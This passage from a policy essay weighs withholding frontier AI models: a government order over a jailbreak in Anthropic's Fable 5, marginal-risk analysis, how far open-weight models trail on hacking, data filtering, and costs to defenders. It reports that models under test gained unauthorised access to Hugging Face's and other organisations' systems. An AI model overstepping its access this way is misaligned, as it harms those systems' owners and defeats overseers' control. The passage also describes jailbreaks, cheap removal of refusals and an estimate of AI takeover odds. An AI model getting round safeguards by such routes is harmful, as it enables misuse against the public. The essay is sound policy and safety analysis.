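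A government could still decide that some model is so dangerous that even one jailbreak is too many. That would amount to banning the model from general use, and officials would need to justify the ban by showing what the model can do. Presenting it as a request for better safeguards suggests that the developer could comply if it tried harder. Requiring a company to have no known jailbreaks also rewards it for searching less thoroughly for them.

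Sacks described a more modest demand, that Anthropic fix the reported flaw or withdraw the model until it did. Companies accept similar terms for other products, and Anthropic might have avoided the order by pausing Fable 5 voluntarily. But the deadline left too little time for a repair. Anthropic said it had 90 minutes, and reviewing the evidence and producing the new classifier took about two weeks.

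The government settled for imperfect safeguards, lifting the controls while the technique still worked in a small fraction of cases and everyone involved expected people to find more jailbreaks. It did not publish a rule for how it would treat the next company. An administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the time Fable 5 returned, officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

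Even people who favour government power over releases disliked how officials had used it. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on AI models might sometimes be justified, but he wanted Congress to write a predictable process into law. He also questioned whether the government was acting for security reasons or out of hostility to Anthropic, after fighting with the company over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

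### Whether people will still report flaws

Amazon's researchers followed the rules of coordinated disclosure when they found a flaw, wrote it up and told the company. Three days after the launch, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to the product. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched".

A developer watching this might conclude that knowing about flaws is risky. A company that invites researchers to test its model and records ten minor jailbreaks gives the government ten possible grounds for an order, which it would not have if the company hadn't looked. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government, Nolan reports. Researchers may also hesitate to report a small flaw if every hospital and software firm using the model could lose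 it overnight as a result. Rivals, however, have an incentive to report flaws to the government, since this might take a competitor's best product off the market. Nothing suggests that this was Amazon's motive, and it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

However, the threat of a shutdown gives companies a strong reason to test harder before release and to act quickly on reported problems. It would work better if the penalty depended on how serious the flaw was and how the company responded, so that a company that found and fixed a minor flaw faced only a light one.

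Some of the steps Anthropic took next make jailbreaks easier to report. It opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks and said it would set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It said it would begin protective measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its fixes so that officials could test them.

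Before releasing models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen government bodies early access to the models and their safeguards, and will provide staff and computing power to help test them. The post does not say who decides whether a model qualifies. More importantly, although Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks, the post mentions no promise from the government about what it will do with the reports. A company that reports a jailbreak still cannot tell whether the government will ask for a fix or set another 90-minute deadline.

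## How much misuse withholding prevents, and what it costs

While Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, anyone who wanted an AI model's help with hacking could still use GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model. Withholding any model prevents less misuse when people can use similar ones. Withholding would prevent all the misuse a release would have led to if nobody else could build anything similar. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model five months later, withholding prevents at most five months of misuse.

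The benefit of withholding a model is roughly the extra harm per month that its release would cause, multiplied by the number of months until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Both numbers are hard to measure, and people who disagree about withholding usually disagree about at least one of them.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the extra harm the release causes. If a free website already lists the ending of every novel, a bookshop protects nobody from spoilers by withdrawing its chatbot, however weak the chatbot's safeguards are. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) measure marginal risk against what people could already do with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They divide the assessment into six steps and apply it to two kinds of misuse.

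| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the threat? | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| What could they do before? | Search for flaws with automated tools | Edit photographs or swap faces; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| What defences existed? | Running the same tools first, paying people to report flaws | Websites removing images after they appear |
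| Is there evidence of added harm? | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Many real cases, because users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person |
| Can people defend against it? | Fairly well, since defenders can use the models too | Poorly, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Old models stay in circulation even if new ones are safer |

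Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add little risk when used to find software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make fake images. Attackers could already find software flaws without open models, and defenders had good ways to respond. Irreversibility doesn't explain the difference, because nobody can recall released weights in either case.

The same six steps help explain why earlier researchers disagreed so much. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies and found that six left out at least one step or covered it only partly, so people arguing about the same models were often answering different questions.

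Kapoor and colleagues' assessment for software is now out of date. They explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but by 2026 models were building exploits and carrying out long simulated attacks by themselves. Anyone who repeated the assessment today would probably find a much higher marginal risk.

A baseline that includes other companies' latest models can hide a danger that grows with every release, as it can in Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. The framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so a low marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

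### How far behind the open models are

How long withholding a model delays misuse depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The best measurements of this concern hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading open models performed about as well on the same tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

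The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute has fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

Other researchers got similar results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, the next version. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study in which Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models were about one doubling behind. If the best closed model could complete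 tasks that take a person three hours, the best open one could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half.

On 8 December AISI published a newer comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three simulated networks the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations four or five months earlier, in June. No open model had reached this level before.

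When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, it expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the Preview, Moonshot gave everyone a comparable model after about seven months.

These figures probably overstate the delay for a skilled attacker, who can jailbreak a closed model instead of waiting for open weights. GPT-5.5, a closed model, made a jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview, and the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. It was somewhat less capable than Mythos Preview, but someone who could break its safeguards gained much of the same help far sooner than they would have from open weights.

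On the other hand, withholding might lengthen the gap. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, but only if they have access to the stronger model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July, although the last stages of training can be quick. If distillation explains much of the catching up, the gap between models on sale understates how long a withheld model would stay ahead.

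Individual comparisons are also uncertain. For example, NIST, which houses the US testing centre CAISI, had to estimate Kimi K3's hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. None of these tests covers biology, where a gap of the same length would matter more.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI calls the gap of four to seven months "a preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a software maker takes the customary 90 days to repair a flaw, its customers have one to four months left to install the repair.

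That head start helps only as far as somebody can repair the flaws found. It is enough for a web browser that updates itself, but much less useful for a hospital whose scanners run on software that nobody maintains. Project Glasswing also ran short of people, since open-source maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them.

Defenders can use closed models' results to estimate what open models will be able to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that beat AISI's hardest simulated network did so without human help in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model may be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

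Organisations can do some preparation without a frontier model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has encouraged them to bring their basic security up to standard, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses its warning about AI progress to all of them. A small firm, for example, can keep its software up to date and its backups offline without joining an access programme.

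Biological defences take longer to build. Governments could require companies that make DNA to check their orders and customers more carefully, but they are unlikely to pass and enforce such a law in five months. The main benefit of a five-month delay in biology is therefore five fewer months of danger.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Withholding a model matters most when the alternative is releasing its weights openly. Researchers value open models because they can study every parameter and adapt the model freely on their own computers, without sending private data to a company. Attackers can do the same without being observed, and the developer can never revoke their access.

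Removing an open model's safeguards is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta to about 1%. Researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. People have removed the safeguards from other large models within days of their release and shared the modified copies on the same websites as the originals.

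Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at other tasks, and the largest models need far more hardware than people have at home. But one criminal group with enough computers could host a model with its safeguards removed and sell access to thousands of customers.

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark gives some idea of what safeguards achieve while they are in place, and what happens without them. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published the pilot results in July 2026. Testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests covering 26 types of terrorist misuse. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak, and the testers did not retry after a refusal. They worded each request three ways, stating a harmful purpose, a harmless one such as research, or no purpose.

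About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers included a warning that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

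Two of the 27 models were copies that other people had deliberately stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received about the same number of requests, the other 25 still gave meaningful help more than a quarter of the time.

Open models with their safeguards intact were not always less safe than closed ones. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. This reflects well on Falcon3's developers, but the model's safeguards offer little protection against someone prepared to remove them. The pilot also provides little evidence about determined attackers, who would try more than once.

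The benchmark is better evidence of marginal risk than a count of refusals would be, because it includes a comparison with web search. But it measures help with answering questions and does not show whether that help would have made an attack succeed.

Hackers may have no safeguards to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Open models can also be very cheap to run. In the July tests, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

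### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could publish a model more safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data in two stages. A program searched for documents containing at least two suspect terms, and a classifier then judged whether they were about dangerous subjects. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search found, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did as well on tests of general knowledge as models trained on unfiltered data.

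The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models whose safeguards had been added afterwards. This was still a modest amount of retraining, about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be harder to get than computing time. Their harmless substitute data came from a project that cost over $200,000, and dangerous data would require rarer expertise.

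Someone who has to supply a filtered model with dangerous documents may need its help less, but the model could still help them understand the documents. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

Moonshot tried a similar approach with hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material therefore took away only 9.5 of the roughly 57 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

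Filtering may have done so much less here because K3.1 Pro had probably already learned a good deal about hacking. Moonshot built it by training Kimi K3 further, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Size may also have mattered. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, over 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

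How well filtering training data works probably depends most on the subject. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small number of documents, but much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to other people's computers. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and a company that wants its model to score that well can't filter out programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. Hacking seems to require both knowledge and general skill, so filtering is likely to work better for biology.

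Moonshot's figures also show how much estimates of marginal risk depend on the choice of test. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro offered attackers nothing new. But on AISI's simulated networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5.

Filtering deprives honest users of some useful knowledge, but a company that hosts its own model could restore part of it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of the missing material and giving only trusted users access to the database. For example, an approved virologist could get help that the company withholds from anonymous customers.

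### What defenders lose

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would have used it well. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos, while their attackers keep using open and foreign models. She compared the restrictions to American export rules of the 1990s, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. Because of those rules, browsers shipped with weak ciphers that made data easy for thieves to steal.

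The comparison with encryption is only partly fair, because encryption mainly protects the person using it, while a model that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Moussouris also wrote that the flaws are the danger rather than the models. That is true of flaws attackers already know about, but an undiscovered flaw does no harm until a person or a model finds it.

The timing of access makes her complaint stronger. A small firm outside the restricted programmes gets a model as capable as Mythos 5 only when somebody publishes one, and criminals get it at the same time. The head start helps the firm only if the makers of its software used the time to fix their products, and it doesn't help protect software the firm wrote itself. Companies that restrict their models could reduce this disadvantage by admitting more small organisations, or by scanning software for them without giving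 them the model.

### Research and concentrated power

Outside researchers lose access too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several kinds of AI safety research require a model's weights, and that companies regularly retire closed models, after which no one can repeat experiments on them. Even AISI, which warns about open weights, uses them in some of its safety research.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. It still concludes that release would probably do more good than harm, because outside research and greater public awareness would make it less likely that AI systems eventually take control from humans. The essay puts the chance of such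 a takeover at roughly 30%. It does not recommend campaigning for these releases.

Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely should draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The essay estimates the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and argues that the other benefits of open weights are probably smaller. It also acknowledges that those benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. It argues that open release would probably be harmful for models that speed up AI research by about half, or that can copy themselves and operate independently.

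A reader of the essay objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Another replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would move to bigger ones. If the objection is right, a developer could publish small models and withhold the largest without hindering much safety research. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in large models, so researchers couldn't study them in small ones.

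Withholding also leaves a few companies to decide on their own what their models will and won't do. If thousands of products depend on one closed model, a single flaw can affect them all. Mills reports that companies already hold far more powerful models than they sell. If so, a company could use such a model for its own business or research while its competitors and the public go without.

Open weights reduce this concentration less than some people hope. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, so few groups could train even those from scratch. Open models also do little about the concentration of chip supply in a few firms. Özcan and colleagues cite a projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run. The economic loss from withholding one set of weights must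 be far smaller, because that figure covers all open-source software and a company can sell access to a model without publishing its weights.

### Harm from models that nobody released

A developer that withholds a model still has to protect it from thieves and from its own staff. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards just as if the developer had published the weights, but defenders will never have seen the model. The risk of theft also grows with time. At a hypothetical 2% a month, it would reach about 11% over six months. A model that nobody else can get is also more tempting to steal.

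A model can also do damage while its developer is testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into Hugging Face's live systems during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of these models was an internal research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

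Companies have to run tests like these before they can decide whether to release a model, so the incidents are not an argument for releasing models sooner. But they are evidence that an unreleased model can hurt people even if nobody steals it. A company that keeps a model for internal use and gives it more work and permissions over time needs to contain it for as long as it runs.

### When a short delay is worth having

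Delaying the most severe harms can be very valuable, even if withholding models only postpones the inevitable, as critics often say. If open models that could help amateurs make biological weapons would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year, a delay of four to seven months would save about 33,000 to 58,000 lives. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the delay would save thousands of lives.

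The estimate is very rough. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so an extra 0.1% chance per year of a similar pandemic means 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an extra chance of about 0.33%, or a worse pandemic. The figure is quite uncertain, according to the essay, mainly because nobody knows how many competent people would want to start a pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that the danger will end at a fixed time, perhaps when DNA suppliers everywhere screen their orders properly, so each month of delay removes a month of danger. If the danger instead lasts equally long whenever it begins, a delay only postpones the deaths. A delay is therefore most valuable when somebody is already building the defence that will replace it.

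The case for a delay is weaker for most hacking. A typical attack does limited damage, and defenders could have used the model too. A five-month delay may be very useful if the makers of important software spend it fixing flaws, but if nobody uses the time, it mostly inconveniences honest customers. Attacks on power grids or hospitals could still be severe enough on their own to justify a delay.

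One company's restraint may also influence others, although Özcan and colleagues warn that one firm can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Some developers of open models have begun to take precautions. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and Moonshot cut its training data even though this lowered its model's score. This gives some support to Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose the policy one would want the whole field to follow. Neither company withheld its model permanently, so the precautions at most delayed misuse.

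### Data that could settle the matter

Most of the numbers in this dispute are guesses because nobody systematically records how attackers use AI. Companies that host their models can search their logs for misuse, but nobody can do this for an open model on a private computer. A count of known incidents will therefore make open models look safer than they are.

Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. To estimate marginal risk, investigators would need to know which model the attacker used in each case, whether its safeguards were intact, and whether the attacker could have managed without the model. Police and security firms could start recording this now. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November offers a rough natural experiment, since an increase in sophisticated attacks by unskilled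 people over the following months would suggest that the restrictions on Mythos had been preventing some attacks.

Controlled trials would be more reliable. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one and randomly assign them web search alone, an older open model or the new model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to biological attacks. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether current models give an advantage.

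Researchers could judge whether defenders use a delay well by studying the flaws that criminals exploit after an equally capable open model appears. They could count how many of those flaws the restricted programme had already found, how many the software makers had fixed, and how many victims had installed the fixes. If the programme had found most of the flaws but few victims had installed fixes, faster repairs would be more useful than a longer delay. Companies could also publish how many defenders they turn away, which would show the scale of the problem Moussouris complains about.

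AISI could also measure the gap in biology, where a few months matter most. It could then compare how long open models take to match withheld models with how long they take to match models on general sale. If they took clearly longer to match withheld models, that would mean withholding slows competitors as well as customers, but developers have withheld too few models so far for a reliable comparison.
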